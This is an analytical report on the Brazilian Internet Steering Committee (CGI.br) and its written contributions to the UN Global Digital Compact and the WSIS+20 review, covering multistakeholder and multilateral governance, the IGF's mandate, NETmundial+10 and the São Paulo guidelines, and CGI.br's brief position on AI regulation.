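# CGI.br's contributions to the UN Global Digital Compact and the WSIS+20 review

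## Background: CGI.br, the two UN processes and two models of governance

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil, or CGI.br) proposes guidelines for the use and development of the Internet in Brazil. Its members come from government, business, civil society and academia. Between April 2023 and December 2025, it sent written contributions to two United Nations processes. One produced the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The other was the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20), which governments concluded in December 2025. States made the decisions in both processes. CGI.br argued for multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part in rule-making alongside governments. Under multilateral governance,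 states negotiate and decide, and at most consult everyone else.

### CGI.br and its executive arm

Santos (2019), in *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil*, dates the committee to an interministerial ordinance of 31 May 1995. Komaitis, in *O golpe silencioso contra a Internet no Brasil*, calls its creation "an audacious experiment in governance", though the praise fits the later committee better than the original. Until 2003 two ministries appointed all the members from business, academia and non-profit organisations, according to *Como participar das eleições para o CGI.br* (2026), an election guide by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 43 Brazilian non-profit and academic organisations. Civil society pressed for a change, which came with *Decreto Nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (Presidência da República, 2003). Organisations in each sector now register as electors and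 choose their representatives by open ballot for three-year terms. Members are unpaid.

The membership list of April 2026, in CGI.br's *Documentos da Cúpula Mundial sobre a Sociedade da Informação +20* (2026), has 21 names.

| Sector | Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 9 | Federal ministries and agencies (8) and the state science secretaries (1) |
| Business | 4 | Access and content providers, telecoms infrastructure firms, the hardware and software industry, and business users elect one each |
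| Third sector | 4 | Non-profit organisations vote |
| Science and technology | 3 | Scientific and technological associations vote |
| Internet expert | 1 | The science ministry chooses |

The elected members hold eleven of the 21 seats. Government has nine, or ten if one counts the expert, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede does. Government is therefore by far the largest bloc, and the science ministry coordinates the committee, even though many people abroad treat it as a model of multistakeholder governance. The committee's habit of working towards consensus before anyone calls a vote softens government's advantage.

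CGI.br sets policy and a separate organisation, NIC.br, carries it out. CGI.br's *Resolução Nº 001/2005* (2005) made NIC.br responsible for registering domain names under .br, Brazil's country domain, and allocating IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network. NIC.br charges for these services at rates that CGI.br approves. The fees cover NIC.br's costs and, with CGI.br's authorisation, fund work to develop the Internet in Brazil, such as the annual household survey of who is online.

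The two also differ in legal status. NIC.br's *Bylaws* establish a private non-profit association with its own registration and finances. CGI.br has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts itself. In FLACSO's *Contrato de Patrocínio* (2025), a sponsorship agreement for a regional meeting on digital government, CGI.br enters the deal "through" NIC.br, which supplies the tax number, address and signatory. CGI.br is neither a state body nor a non-governmental organisation. Brazilians have learned to work around this, but the UN sorts its participants into categories, and in 2024 CGI.br failed to gain accreditation to the summit that adopted the Compact.

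While CGI.br was recommending its model to the UN, some Brazilian legislators wanted to dismantle it. Bill 4557/2024 would place CGI.br under Anatel, the telecoms regulator, give Anatel authority over domain names and IP addresses, and change the committee's composition. Its justification is the need to regulate social media. In June 2025 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, published its *Open Letter to Brazil's Lawmakers and Regulators* (2025) against the bill, arguing that this justification confuses the platforms with the infrastructure beneath them.

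### WSIS and the questions Tunis left open

Governments held WSIS in two parts. According to the United Nations' summary, in Geneva in 2003 they agreed on a declaration of principles and a plan of action with eleven Action Lines, the fields of work through which UN agencies pursue the summit's goals. They did not agree on who should govern the Internet. Much of the disagreement concerned ICANN, the private corporation that coordinates the world's domain names, which the United States government then oversaw. The heads of state recorded "differing views" on whether the existing institutions were suitable and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. The Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG, 2005) met four times between November 2004 and June 2005 to prepare for the second part of the summit.

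That summit, held in Tunis in November 2005, produced WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), which diplomats still cite in their arguments. Under the working definition in paragraph 34, Internet governance is the work of governments, business and civil society, each in its own role, in developing and applying "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the Internet evolves and how people use it. In paragraph 35, governments reserved "policy authority" over public policy issues for themselves as a sovereign right. They credited business with an important technical and economic role, and civil society with an important role "especially at community level". Both supporters and critics of existing arrangements can cite the document, since it includes the findings that these arrangements "have worked effectively" (paragraph 55)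 and that current mechanisms do not adequately address many international policy issues (paragraph 60).

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of this bargain. In paragraph 72, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for dialogue among all stakeholders and gave it twelve tasks, including discussing public policy issues, connecting bodies whose work overlaps, spreading good practice, strengthening developing countries' participation, and identifying emerging issues. It could also "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight function, cannot make binding decisions, and has no role in the Internet's technical operation. Governments also asked for a review within five years to consider whether the forum should continue, so its initial mandate was provisional.

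The Tunis Agenda also responded to states that wanted more than a discussion. Its paragraph 69 recognises the need for "enhanced cooperation" to enable governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their role in international Internet policy, though not in day-to-day technical matters. Governments asked the Secretary-General to start a process but created no new body for it. According to CircleID (2013), an online publication about the Internet industry, the wording came from European Union treaties, where it describes some members going further than the rest, as in the Schengen area. It let both sides save face, because supporters of the existing system could say that nothing had to change, while those dissatisfied with it could say that new mechanisms might follow. APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, attributed the phrase's early success to "creative ambiguity".

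Two working groups have failed to resolve the ambiguity, and neither could agree on recommendations. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the intergovernmental body that reviews progress on WSIS, set up the first in 2013 and the second in 2016. A Brazilian ambassador, Benedicto Fonseca Filho, chaired the second group, which had 22 member states and 20 members from outside government. CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) records that this group met five times and remained divided over the purpose and scope of the process, including whether it needed a new institution.

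By then the original grievance had partly gone, because the United States had given up its oversight of the Internet's core resources in 2016. Digital Watch's *Enhanced Cooperation in the Digital Age* (2025) reports that speakers at a WSIS+20 panel in July 2025 still disagreed about whether this had settled the matter. Jimson Olufuye, speaking for the private sector, thought it largely had. Anriette Esterhuysen of APC answered that the pressing concerns had moved to subjects such as artificial intelligence, and that unequal power between countries remained the root of the problem. Her reading better explains why the phrase has survived, since governments would have had little reason to keep returning to it after 2016 if ICANN had been their only complaint.

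### The Global Digital Compact and the overlap with WSIS

The Compact has separate origins. CGI.br's *Pacto para o Futuro, Pacto Digital Global e Declaração sobre Visões Futuras* (2026) traces it to a panel on digital cooperation that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2018. In 2021 he proposed a compact in his report *Our Common Agenda*. Its purpose, according to *The Global Digital Compact* by Correa, Danish and colleagues (2023), was to set out shared principles for "an open, free and secure digital future for all". The subjects included connecting people who are still offline, data protection, human rights online and artificial intelligence. Correa and colleagues, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, saw a practical case for the compact because digital issues were spread across trade, health, telecoms and cultural bodies, and poorer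 countries lacked the staff to follow them all.

Anyone could contribute to the consultations, but states negotiated the text. The ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda led the process, and Zambia later took Rwanda's place. They worked with the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. João Brant, the Brazilian government's secretary for digital policy, told CGI.br in October 2024 that the talks had been rather closed and had left little time between drafts, according to minutes that CGI.br (2024) published.

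The same minutes show why the Compact unsettled people attached to WSIS. Henrique Faulhaber, a business member, asked about the difference between "Internet governance" and "digital governance". The IGF had long discussed all kinds of digital issues as "Internet governance". If the UN now treated digital governance as a separate, larger field, the forum might be left with only narrow technical issues. Location also mattered, because the Compact strengthened the Secretary-General's office in New York, whereas WSIS had spread its work among several UN agencies and an open forum. The Compact also came fifteen months before the WSIS review, early enough to settle questions that the review was supposed to examine. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Road to WSIS+20* likewise describes the Compact and the UN's new digital office as "reshaping the governance landscape" ahead of the review.

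Some CGI.br members did not share the worry. James Görgen, an alternate member from the development ministry, thought it was a mistake to tie definitions to a twenty-year-old process. Brant welcomed more coordination by the Secretary-General because he thought two decades without firm decision-making had let the large platforms dominate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | Sweden and Rwanda hold consultations on the Compact |
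| April 2023 | CGI.br sends its contribution to the Compact |
| May 2023 | The Secretary-General publishes a policy brief with his proposals |
| September 2023 | The two ambassadors publish an issues paper |
| 29–30 April 2024 | CGI.br convenes the NETmundial+10 conference in São Paulo |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future |
| April 2025 | CSTD completes its twenty-year report on WSIS |
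| June–July 2025 | The IGF meets in Norway; UN agencies hold the WSIS+20 High-Level Event |
| 17 December 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 80/173, which concludes WSIS+20 |

### The case for each model

Supporters of multistakeholder governance first point to expertise. Private companies, universities and volunteers run most of the Internet, so a rule written without them may not work. Coalizão Direitos na Rede gives the example of Brazil's campaign against spam. In 2009 the international press called the country the "king of spam". By 2015 it had fallen to 25th place in the rankings, after a CGI.br commission brought together engineers from the telecoms regulator, the justice ministry, non-governmental organisations and companies. The coalition campaigns for a stronger CGI.br, so it has an interest in telling this story, but its explanation is plausible because none of those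 parties could, on its own, have changed how the networks handled e-mail.

The next argument is openness, since people who do not trust their government to speak for them can speak for themselves. This leads to the argument with the most force in UN debates, protection against state control. Correa and colleagues note that developed countries have long argued that an Internet body made up only of states would open the way to censorship. CGI.br's 2009 net neutrality principle shows how a mixed body can guard against this. CGI.br's members, including ministries, agreed that only technical and ethical criteria may justify filtering or favouring traffic, which rules out political and commercial motives.

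The case for multilateral governance begins with sovereign equality. In the General Assembly, a small state has the same vote as the United States, without having to pay for a delegation of lobbyists. Governments can also write their agreements into law and enforce them. Citizens can hold governments to account for the result, at least where there are elections, whereas a company's delegate at an open forum answers to the company. Eugênio Garcia, the Brazilian ambassador who wrote the preface to CGI.br's edition of the WSIS+20 outcome, defends governments' "legitimate authority" to regulate the digital sphere and protect their citizens, and in the same pages welcomes a stronger IGF.

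Correa and colleagues report that most developing countries believe the multistakeholder model magnifies private lobbying to the public's detriment, and that they object to American dominance of bodies such as ICANN. In the dispute over the .amazon top-level domain, for example, the countries of the Amazon forest objected at ICANN that giving the name to the American retailer would privatise it, but the retailer won. Hill (2018), in *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues*, lists problems that had worsened or become pressing since WSIS: the digital divide, spam, security and privacy. Some critics take these problems as evidence that the current mechanisms have failed, though they don't show that an intergovernmental body would have done better.

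Each side is more convincing when it criticises the other's model than when it defends its own. Multistakeholder meetings may be open to everyone, but some people cannot afford to travel to them, while companies can send staff to every one. Multilateral negotiations give governments an equal vote, but that does little to help a ministry with two officials on digital policy, and many governments do want to censor. Renata Mielli, CGI.br's coordinator, complained in the October 2024 meeting that people often exploit the opposition between the models for ends that have little to do with improving either. Governments did not treat the models as mutually exclusive in the Tunis Agenda, where paragraph 73 describes the IGF as "multilateral, multi-stakeholder, democratic and transparent".

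Brazil had tried to combine the two models before. In April 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, it hosted the first NETmundial in São Paulo, where governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society worked on a common statement. Its central idea, which participants in the successor conference, NETmundial+10, ratified in 2024, was that whoever manages the Internet should treat it as a resource belonging to the whole world and serve the public interest, while respecting international law and human rights. States make international law, and at NETmundial they affirmed it in a text they had written with other groups. But the statement was not binding, and the first working group on enhanced cooperation ended without agreement that year. The São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines applied the idea to the conduct of multilateral negotiations a decade later.

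## April 2023: what CGI.br asked of the Global Digital Compact

CGI.br approved its contribution to the Compact, *Inputs to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), on 28 April 2023. The English version is ten pages long. The UN consultation set seven topics: connecting everyone, avoiding fragmentation of the Internet, data protection, human rights online, discrimination and misleading content, artificial intelligence, and digital commons. Under each, CGI.br listed "core principles" and then commitments or actions. Contributors could also add a topic of their own, and CGI.br wrote nearly three pages on global cooperation and the relationship between UN processes.

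The contribution grew out of CGI.br's working group on platform regulation, as Renata Mielli recalled in minutes CGI.br published in 2024. Henrique Faulhaber coordinated the group, which was then running a public consultation in Brazil on how to regulate digital platforms. In May 2023, the group had eleven members from every sector, only two of them from government.

Platforms also took up most of the April meeting, according to its minutes (CGI.br, 2023). The Chamber of Deputies was about to vote on Bill 2630, which would have made platforms liable for some of their users' content. CGI.br's members agreed that social networks, messaging services and search engines are not neutral intermediaries, because they recommend content and take money to promote it. They accepted new exceptions to the rule that limits platforms' liability, including one for paid promotion.

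CGI.br was more cautious with the UN than it had been at home on the same day. Under topic 5, it wrote that liability rules should fit "the updated dynamics of the Internet" while protecting freedom of expression, and that action against illegal activity should "firstly" target those directly responsible.

### A larger job for the Internet Governance Forum

CGI.br wanted the IGF to be the main place for discussing the Compact and carrying it out. The forum would continuously assess what countries and other stakeholders had achieved against the Compact's goals, with help from national and regional forums on the same questions. CGI.br runs the Brazilian forum, so the proposal would also give it work, which it had the experience to do. It had already planned a main session on the Compact for that year's Brazilian forum.

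The IGF would have to change first. Its mandate was still temporary, and CGI.br suggested making the forum "a permanent digital cooperation arena" with enough staff and money. It also asked for professional fundraising, so that the forum could plan years ahead, and for more diverse participation and better contact with policymakers. It wanted the forum's meetings to produce policy recommendations and "concrete solutions". The Tunis Agenda already allowed the forum to make recommendations. Many of CGI.br's ideas came from the UN's earlier panel on digital cooperation and a proposal called IGF Plus.

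CGI.br worded most of this as things the IGF "could" or "may" do. It gave no budget and did not suggest who should pay, which left governments free to praise the forum without committing anything to it.

CGI.br was firmer about the order of events. It said the Compact should build on WSIS, NETmundial and the digital cooperation panel, and that negotiators should coordinate with the WSIS+20 review to avoid "overlapping and contradictions" and should not pre-empt it. But CGI.br also wanted WSIS to catch up with technologies that had become important since the 2015 review, and suggested that the Compact could reflect the same issues. That suggestion was hard to reconcile with leaving the review open, because governments that settled their approach to new technologies in 2024 were unlikely to start afresh in 2025, even if they kept the two texts consistent.

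While CGI.br looked to the IGF on other issues, it turned to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, for the fair allocation of radio spectrum and satellite orbits. States make the decisions at the ITU. Spectrum is scarce and signals cross borders, so somebody has to divide it up, which a discussion forum like the IGF can't do.

### Artificial intelligence

Topic 6 had the title "Regulation of artificial intelligence". CGI.br answered with three principles and three commitments, in less than a page.

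The principles are general. CGI.br recognised AI as an emerging technology that could transform many parts of social life, in both positive and harmful ways. It wanted people to use AI to develop the digital ecosystem "with innovation and responsibility", and to take a holistic, ethically responsible and human-centred approach to discussions about AI and its effects.

The commitments mainly concern how those discussions should run. All stakeholders should discuss AI's development and use in "multiple governance debates", so that more views inform research, deployment and risk reduction, and to protect fundamental rights. Participants should keep reviewing the capacities they need to deal with new challenges. CGI.br also said that AI development, standards and governance should include ethics, privacy and security by design, and consistent transparency and accountability. "By design" means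 that engineers consider these things from the start.

CGI.br also mentioned AI briefly under other topics. Under misleading content, it observed that algorithms make it harder to tell human action from automated action. Under its own topic, it asked for research funding for environmental technologies, including AI.

Under a heading about regulation, CGI.br did not ask anyone to regulate AI. It proposed no national or international institution to oversee AI, no binding rules, no banned uses, and no risk threshold above which a system would need stricter treatment. It also did not say who would have to be transparent, or to whom.

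Lack of preparation probably explains much of this. Three weeks after the submission, Faulhaber told his colleagues that CGI.br's working group on AI was at a standstill and asked them to decide what they expected of it, according to the May minutes (CGI.br, 2023). Mielli asked the group to meet and come back with a scope and a work plan. The text may also be thin because ministries, companies and activists had to agree on it, but the same people agreed on specific exceptions to platform liability on the day they approved the submission.

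They also had concrete worries about AI that do not appear in the AI section. In the April debate on Bill 2630, Faulhaber warned that automated moderation would misjudge context and could amount to censorship. Rafael Evangelista, an academic member, asked whether humans could review every removal, and Mielli replied that this was impossible.

The Southern Alliance for the Global Digital Compact gave a more specific answer to the same question. Five non-governmental organisations, from Brazil, India, Bolivia, Kenya and Nigeria, formed the alliance in early 2023. For each topic, one organisation wrote a draft and another, from a different continent, reviewed it.

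| Issue | CGI.br | The alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Nobody in particular | Separate lists for governments, companies, academics, civil society and international institutions |
| Banned uses | None | Social scoring and reputation systems that restrict access to social rights |
| Oversight | Transparency and accountability mechanisms, in general | Independent oversight of development and use; a public, searchable database of high-risk AI |
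| Assessing harm | Multistakeholder debate on reducing risks | Human rights impact assessments open to public scrutiny |
| People affected | Protection of fundamental rights | Explanation and review of automated decisions that affect human rights |
| Trade agreements | Not mentioned | Exceptions, so that protection of source code does not block AI regulation |

The alliance also asked for closer international monitoring of how countries in the Global North collect and process data from the South. CGI.br's AI section has nothing on this, although inequality between countries comes up elsewhere in its submission.

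Five organisations that campaign for digital rights can agree on a ban more easily than a committee that includes ministries and telecoms firms. But the alliance was equally committed to multistakeholder governance. It said regulation should be a collective effort, not a state monopoly, and wanted a mixed committee to supervise regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems while a regulator monitors them. CGI.br could have asked for such things without giving up its principles. The alliance also left gaps. It did not define "high-risk" and relied on existing international institutions to supervise the result.

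### What "multilateral" meant

Under topic 7, on digital commons, CGI.br called for Internet governance to be "transparent, multilateral and democratic", with every part of society involved. In UN usage, "multilateral" means conducted among governments. Read that way, the word conflicts with CGI.br's usual support for multistakeholder governance.

The sentence repeats, word for word, the second of the ten principles in CGI.br's *Principles for the governance and use of the Internet*, adopted in 2009. Eight of the ten appear verbatim in the submission, most of them under topic 7. The two missing ones concern open standards and the legal environment.

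CGI.br had written these principles for Brazil. When one member suggested during the drafting that they add something on domain names and intellectual property, the coordinator, Augusto Gadelha, replied that the content dealt only with national matters, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reuniões dos dias 12 e 13 de Março de 2009* (2009). The resulting resolution, CGI.br's *Princípios para a Governança e Uso da Internet no Brasil* (2009), kept the country's name in its title. A country has only one national government, so "multilateral" can hardly have meant negotiation between states. The natural reading is "many-sided", with government as one of the sides. The rest of the sentence supports this reading, though no surviving explanation from the drafters settles the question.

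The wording probably also draws partly on WSIS. In paragraph 29 of the Tunis Agenda, governments had called for the Internet's international management to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and for business and civil society to take a full part in it. If CGI.br borrowed these adjectives, it took them from a statement about international management and applied them within Brazil.

CGI.br's principles received international attention again in 2013. After Snowden's disclosures, President Dilma Rousseff cited them at the UN General Assembly and called for "democratic, multilateral and open" governance of the Internet. CGI.br (2013) passed a resolution supporting her. Listeners at the UN could easily have understood "multilateral" in its diplomatic sense. A few months later, participants in the first NETmundial chose a clearer term, calling for "democratic, multistakeholder processes"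 in the *Internet Governance Process Principles* (NETmundial, 2014). CGI.br still used "multilateral" in 2023, although the wording from NETmundial, held in its own city, was better known internationally.

According to the April 2023 minutes, some members had suggested changes to passages that came from the 2009 principles. Hartmut Glaser, CGI.br's executive secretary, said that the committee had approved those principles and that its staff had avoided anything that might diverge from them. The staff therefore left the old sentences unchanged and added the suggestions separately. CGI.br had formally adopted the principles to guide its decisions, as Afonso (2010) told an international mailing list in *Brazilian Internet Principles*. They were also the main inspiration for the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on Internet rights, according to CGI.br's *CGI e o Marco Civil*.

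According to the minutes, nobody objected to "multilateral", but Luciano Mazza, a guest from the foreign ministry, asked why the text did not explicitly name governments among the actors and worried about how this would look in discussions abroad. Mozart Tenório, from the telecoms regulator, added that some people saw the Compact as a rival to the ITU, where certain governments were dominant, and that there might be a tendency to hide governments. The staff answered that the principles treat government as part of society and that other passages deal with the role of states.

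This makes it hard to read the sentence as a concession to state control. The submission also uses "multilateral" only once and "multistakeholder" a dozen times. Still, Mazza had a point about the language. Negotiators don't look up a Brazilian resolution before they quote a text, so supporters of state-led governance could use the sentence against CGI.br.

### Sovereignty and a single Internet

CGI.br addressed the role of states more directly under topic 2. It wrote that the global network needs "some level of uniformity" to work smoothly and fairly, and that the world must also preserve the sovereignty and diversity of states and peoples. It called these expectations compatible.

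CGI.br proposed keeping the Internet's technical core common while letting national laws differ. It asked all stakeholders to prevent actions that break the network's cohesion, and states to protect the core functions and technologies that make it a single Internet. Countries could keep their own laws but would cooperate through shared frameworks so that their legal systems worked together, which CGI.br called "legal interoperability". In data protection, for instance, governments would resolve conflicts of jurisdiction so that users kept their rights when their data crossed a border.

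When a court orders providers to block a foreign service that ignores its rulings, the country exercises its sovereignty, but its residents lose access to part of the global Internet. CGI.br asked states to avoid "any shutdowns and blocking", especially where these harm fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. It did not say whether a court order made a difference or who should decide, questions that any country wanting to regulate foreign platforms will soon have to answer.

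### The Secretary-General's proposal of May 2023

The Secretary-General published his own ideas a month later in the United Nations' policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). He took a narrower position on shutdowns than CGI.br, asking states to avoid "blanket" ones and to keep targeted measures proportionate, transparent and consistent with human rights law. He went much further than CGI.br on AI, asking governments to set up a high-level advisory body with experts from states, UN agencies, industry, universities and civil society, which could recommend options for international standards. He also wanted governments to consider prohibiting uses of technology that cannot be justified under human rights law.

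For CGI.br the more important proposal was an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which the Secretary-General would convene. Governments, companies and civil society would meet there to review progress on the Compact, share lessons and identify policy solutions, but not to negotiate agreements. The forum would be a hub, with existing bodies as its spokes. The IGF would be one of these, supporting the Compact's objectives on "Internet governance" alongside technical bodies such as ICANN.

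This gave a new forum the job that CGI.br had requested for the IGF. The forum would also have an advisory group, an annual report from the UN Secretariat and possibly a trust fund to help civil society take part, the sort of support CGI.br thought the IGF lacked. The Secretary-General promised the IGF and WSIS an "important role" in carrying out the Compact. But the IGF would have been one contributor among several, without the job of reviewing their combined work, and would have lost its claim to be the place where digital debates converge.

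The Secretary-General wanted a hub because dozens of bodies were discussing digital policy, often without much contact, and gaps remained in subjects such as data and AI. CGI.br's own list of improvements implied that the IGF was not yet equipped to fill those gaps. But although he wanted to reduce duplication, he proposed a second annual meeting that would bring together many of the same people and, like the IGF, take no binding decisions. Giving the IGF the extra staff and money would have been simpler. It would also have kept the work in a forum where engineers and academics already had a recognised place, whereas he described the new one as "tripartite", with no separate place for either group.

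The concern remained at the IGF's meeting in Kyoto in October 2023. Faulhaber (2023) reported to CGI.br that moving digital subjects from the forum to the Compact raised doubts about how the UN would guarantee the dialogue between sectors that the IGF already offered. He also reported that the Kyoto discussions strengthened the idea of holding NETmundial+10 in Brazil the following year, to debate the IGF's future and how to respond to the Compact's agenda.

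## 2024: NETmundial+10 and the adoption of the Compact

CGI.br held NETmundial+10 in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024, five months before governments adopted the Compact. It hoped to influence the Compact negotiations and the later WSIS+20 review with a statement from governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society. According to the DNS Research Federation's *NetMundial+10* (2024), people had questioned beforehand whether another event would be useful in a crowded year, and whether anyone could repeat the success of the 2014 meeting.

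### How the conference wrote its statement

CGI.br was the only host of NETmundial+10, whereas the Brazilian government had co-hosted the first NETmundial. CGI.br set up a High-Level Executive Committee, chaired by Renata Mielli and with members from every sector, which designed an online consultation. The questionnaire was open from 1 to 15 April, according to the final report by NETmundial+10 (2024). Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements, ranked twelve draft guidelines by importance, and suggested their own wording.

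The organisers received 154 written contributions. According to CGI.br's *NETmundial+10 Snapshot* (2024), 62 came from civil society and only ten from governments. The contributions informed a draft statement, which participants discussed and amended in three working sessions during the conference. The final, non-binding statement gives a total of more than 700 participants, in person and online. CGI.br's breakdown adds up to 641, 422 of whom attended in person.

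NETmundial+10 was organised in a rush. According to minutes published by CGI.br (2024), Mielli told her colleagues in May that CGI.br had underestimated the work, should have considered postponing the event, and had left too much to two staff members. Hartmut Glaser, the executive secretary, reported that the event had cost less than expected.

### The São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines

Participants agreed that the ten process principles of 2014, such as transparency and accountability, were still valid but that nobody had fully applied them. They therefore wrote the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which consist of thirteen guidelines and twelve recommended steps. These can help organisers design a process and help critics check whether a process described as multistakeholder really is. Participants also wanted governments to draw on the guidelines to improve multilateral negotiations.

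Under the first guideline, organisers should pay attention to inequalities of power between participants and give people the information, resources and skills they need to take part. The next few cover informed discussion, fair treatment, human rights, language and accessibility. Everyone shares responsibility for the outcome, although governments keep the main duty to protect human rights. Processes should also adapt to new technologies, have a way of resolving conflicts, draw on local and regional views, consider long-term effects, and train participants, especially those from developing countries. Organisers should aim for practical results and cooperate with other forums to avoid duplication.

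The twelve steps follow a process from beginning to end.

| Stage | Recommended steps |
|---|---|
| Preparation | 1. Define the issue. 2. Identify the people and organisations it affects, as flexibly as possible |
| Participation | 3. Engage them throughout. 4. Share full information. 5. Ensure that participation is equitable. 6. Help people talk to one another |
| Drafting | 7. Write a draft and consult the wider community. 8. Revise it, and explain how comments were considered and why |
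| Decision | 9. Decide together. 10. Give the wider community a way to react if the result goes against its interests |
| Follow-up | 11. Carry out decisions and hold people to their commitments. 12. Monitor progress and adapt |

Steps 8 and 10 are the most demanding for organisers. Under step 8, a government that holds a consultation would have to show what it did with the comments, not just claim to have listened. Step 10 would give outsiders some power over a finished text, although participants did not explain how a "wider community" would exercise it.

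They also did not define consensus. In July 2024, CGI.br's members agreed that their own meetings reach consensus when a majority in each sector supports a proposal, according to the minutes (CGI.br, 2024). Under this rule, a whole sector can block a decision but a single objector can't. Percival Henriques, who represents non-profit organisations, protested that the majority was already passing over the minority. The rule depends on CGI.br's fixed seats, because members have to know who belongs to each sector to count its majority, and a global process open to anyone has no fixed list of members by sector.

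Participants called the guidelines a living document and recommended that the IGF maintain them, since NETmundial+10 was a stand-alone event. The IGF was open to every sector, worked between its annual meetings and had links to national and regional forums. Participants hoped it would apply the guidelines to its own work and develop them, for instance by finding ways to measure whether organisers follow them. However, the IGF's mandate ran only until 2025, and governments had not yet decided whether to renew it.

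### Messages to the Compact and WSIS+20

The statement from CGI.br's own conference includes a request to renew the IGF for at least ten years. This is more modest than the permanent forum CGI.br had suggested in 2023.

Participants otherwise gave the Compact's negotiators much the same advice as CGI.br had a year earlier. They said governments should avoid creating new bodies where they could strengthen existing ones, and should use the IGF to follow up and monitor the Compact. They also proposed a clearer division of labour, in which UN agencies would work with the IGF through the WSIS Action Lines and CSTD would give governments a place to discuss progress among themselves. Including CSTD was sensible because governments were unlikely to leave the whole review to a forum in which they had no special status.

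The message to WSIS+20 was vaguer. Participants asked governments to take the statement into account, make digital policy processes more inclusive, transparent and accountable, and pay attention to environmental sustainability and emerging technologies.

They mentioned AI by name only once, as an example of a disruptive technology that brings both opportunities and challenges. In the working session on UN processes, a participant objected that the draft's list of other relevant processes was incomplete and suggested adding data governance, AI and regulation. The rapporteur noted that nobody could list every initiative, and the final text has no list. This is understandable because the conference was about how to make decisions, but it meant that CGI.br had still not put forward a substantive position on AI when governments were negotiating one.

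### Who gets a seat?

The harshest review was *The Disappointing NETmundial+10* (2024) by the Internet Governance Project, an academic group based in the United States. The group accused CGI.br of appointing itself the guardian of multistakeholder governance and filling the committees with people it liked, and complained that the consultation had played no apparent role in the outcome.

The complaint about the consultation is wrong, because the first eleven guidelines in the final list follow respondents' ranking of the twelve drafts exactly, apart from the merger of two similar items on respect and fairness. Empowering stakeholders came first and informed discussion second in both lists. The last two guidelines, on cooperation with other forums and practical results, are additions. However, the organisers had written the twelve drafts, so the public mostly reordered and amended the organisers'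 ideas.

The complaint about the committee is partly fair. Four of its six chairs and co-chairs came from Latin America and the other two from Europe. North Americans represented civil society and business, but not academia or the technical community.

The project's main objection was that participants had imagined a world without conflicts of interest, where everyone joins every process as an equal. It argued that institutions grow out of conflict, and that anyone proposing one has to decide what it will govern, what leverage it will have and who will be represented. It gave the example of AI, where an institution would need leverage over chips, data, models and applications, which no single authority has.

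CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) had already defended the guidelines. It argues that if trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities sit at the same table and nobody addresses the difference in power, the outcome will be superficial or even manipulative. The guidelines are valuable because they start from that problem. This is a good answer to the charge of naivety, and the guideline on resolving conflicts supports it. However, participants did not say who would pay to help weaker groups or how many seats each group should have. CGI.br settles both questions in Brazil with domain fees and fixed seats, but nobody has worked out a global equivalent.

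### From São Paulo to New York

Kaspar (2024), in *NETmundial +10*, counted government representatives from only 15 countries in São Paulo, and most of the official interventions came from Brazil, a few Western states and the European Commission. She suggested several reasons for the low turnout, including the short notice, the lack of a government co-host, and the many other places where governments could now discuss digital policy. She hoped governments might still take up the guidelines later. In December 2024, a group of governments cited them in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on the Future of the Multistakeholder Approach at the UN* (2024), but these governments already favoured the approach.

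A few hours after participants finished the statement, copies of states' responses to the Compact's first draft began to circulate among them, according to DFRLab's *Internet governance interrupted* (2024). The G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at the UN, had spent more than a week in New York preparing a joint response. DFRLab, part of an American think tank, saw their position as an alarming encroachment on the Internet's technical architecture. Brazil's diplomats were negotiating through the G77 while its Internet committee was defending the existing institutions, but this does not show how far Brazil agreed with the joint response.

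In a civil society statement published by APC, some campaigners argued that governments should pay for basic public digital goods and move towards accountable global governance of data and AI. They called the existing situation, driven by corporate self-interest, "untenable".

There is no sign that CGI.br commented on any of the 2024 drafts. When Mielli recounted the committee's part in the process that October, she mentioned its 2023 contribution and its attempt to attend the summit. The NETmundial+10 statement was the closest thing to a comment, but a conference wrote it and CGI.br could not have revised it as the drafts changed. Other Brazilians did respond, including Data Privacy Brasil, whose *Position on the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future*, written with four partner organisations, came out in May after the first draft.

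CGI.br also tried to register for the Summit of the Future, the September meeting at which governments would adopt the Compact. It did not fit any of the UN's applicant categories because it has no legal personality, and its application failed despite support from Brazilian diplomats. Attending as NIC.br, a private association, would have hidden the government's presence on the committee. The presidency's communication secretariat, where João Brant was responsible for digital policy, took part for Brazil.

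### What governments adopted

In the Compact, governments described the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing Internet governance and promised to support broader participation from developing countries. CGI.br had wanted them to make the forum permanent and put it in charge of monitoring the Compact, but they did neither. However, they dropped the Secretary-General's plan for an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which would have monitored the Compact instead, and left the main review to the General Assembly. This was probably the best outcome CGI.br could realistically get once governments had decided to keep the review for themselves.

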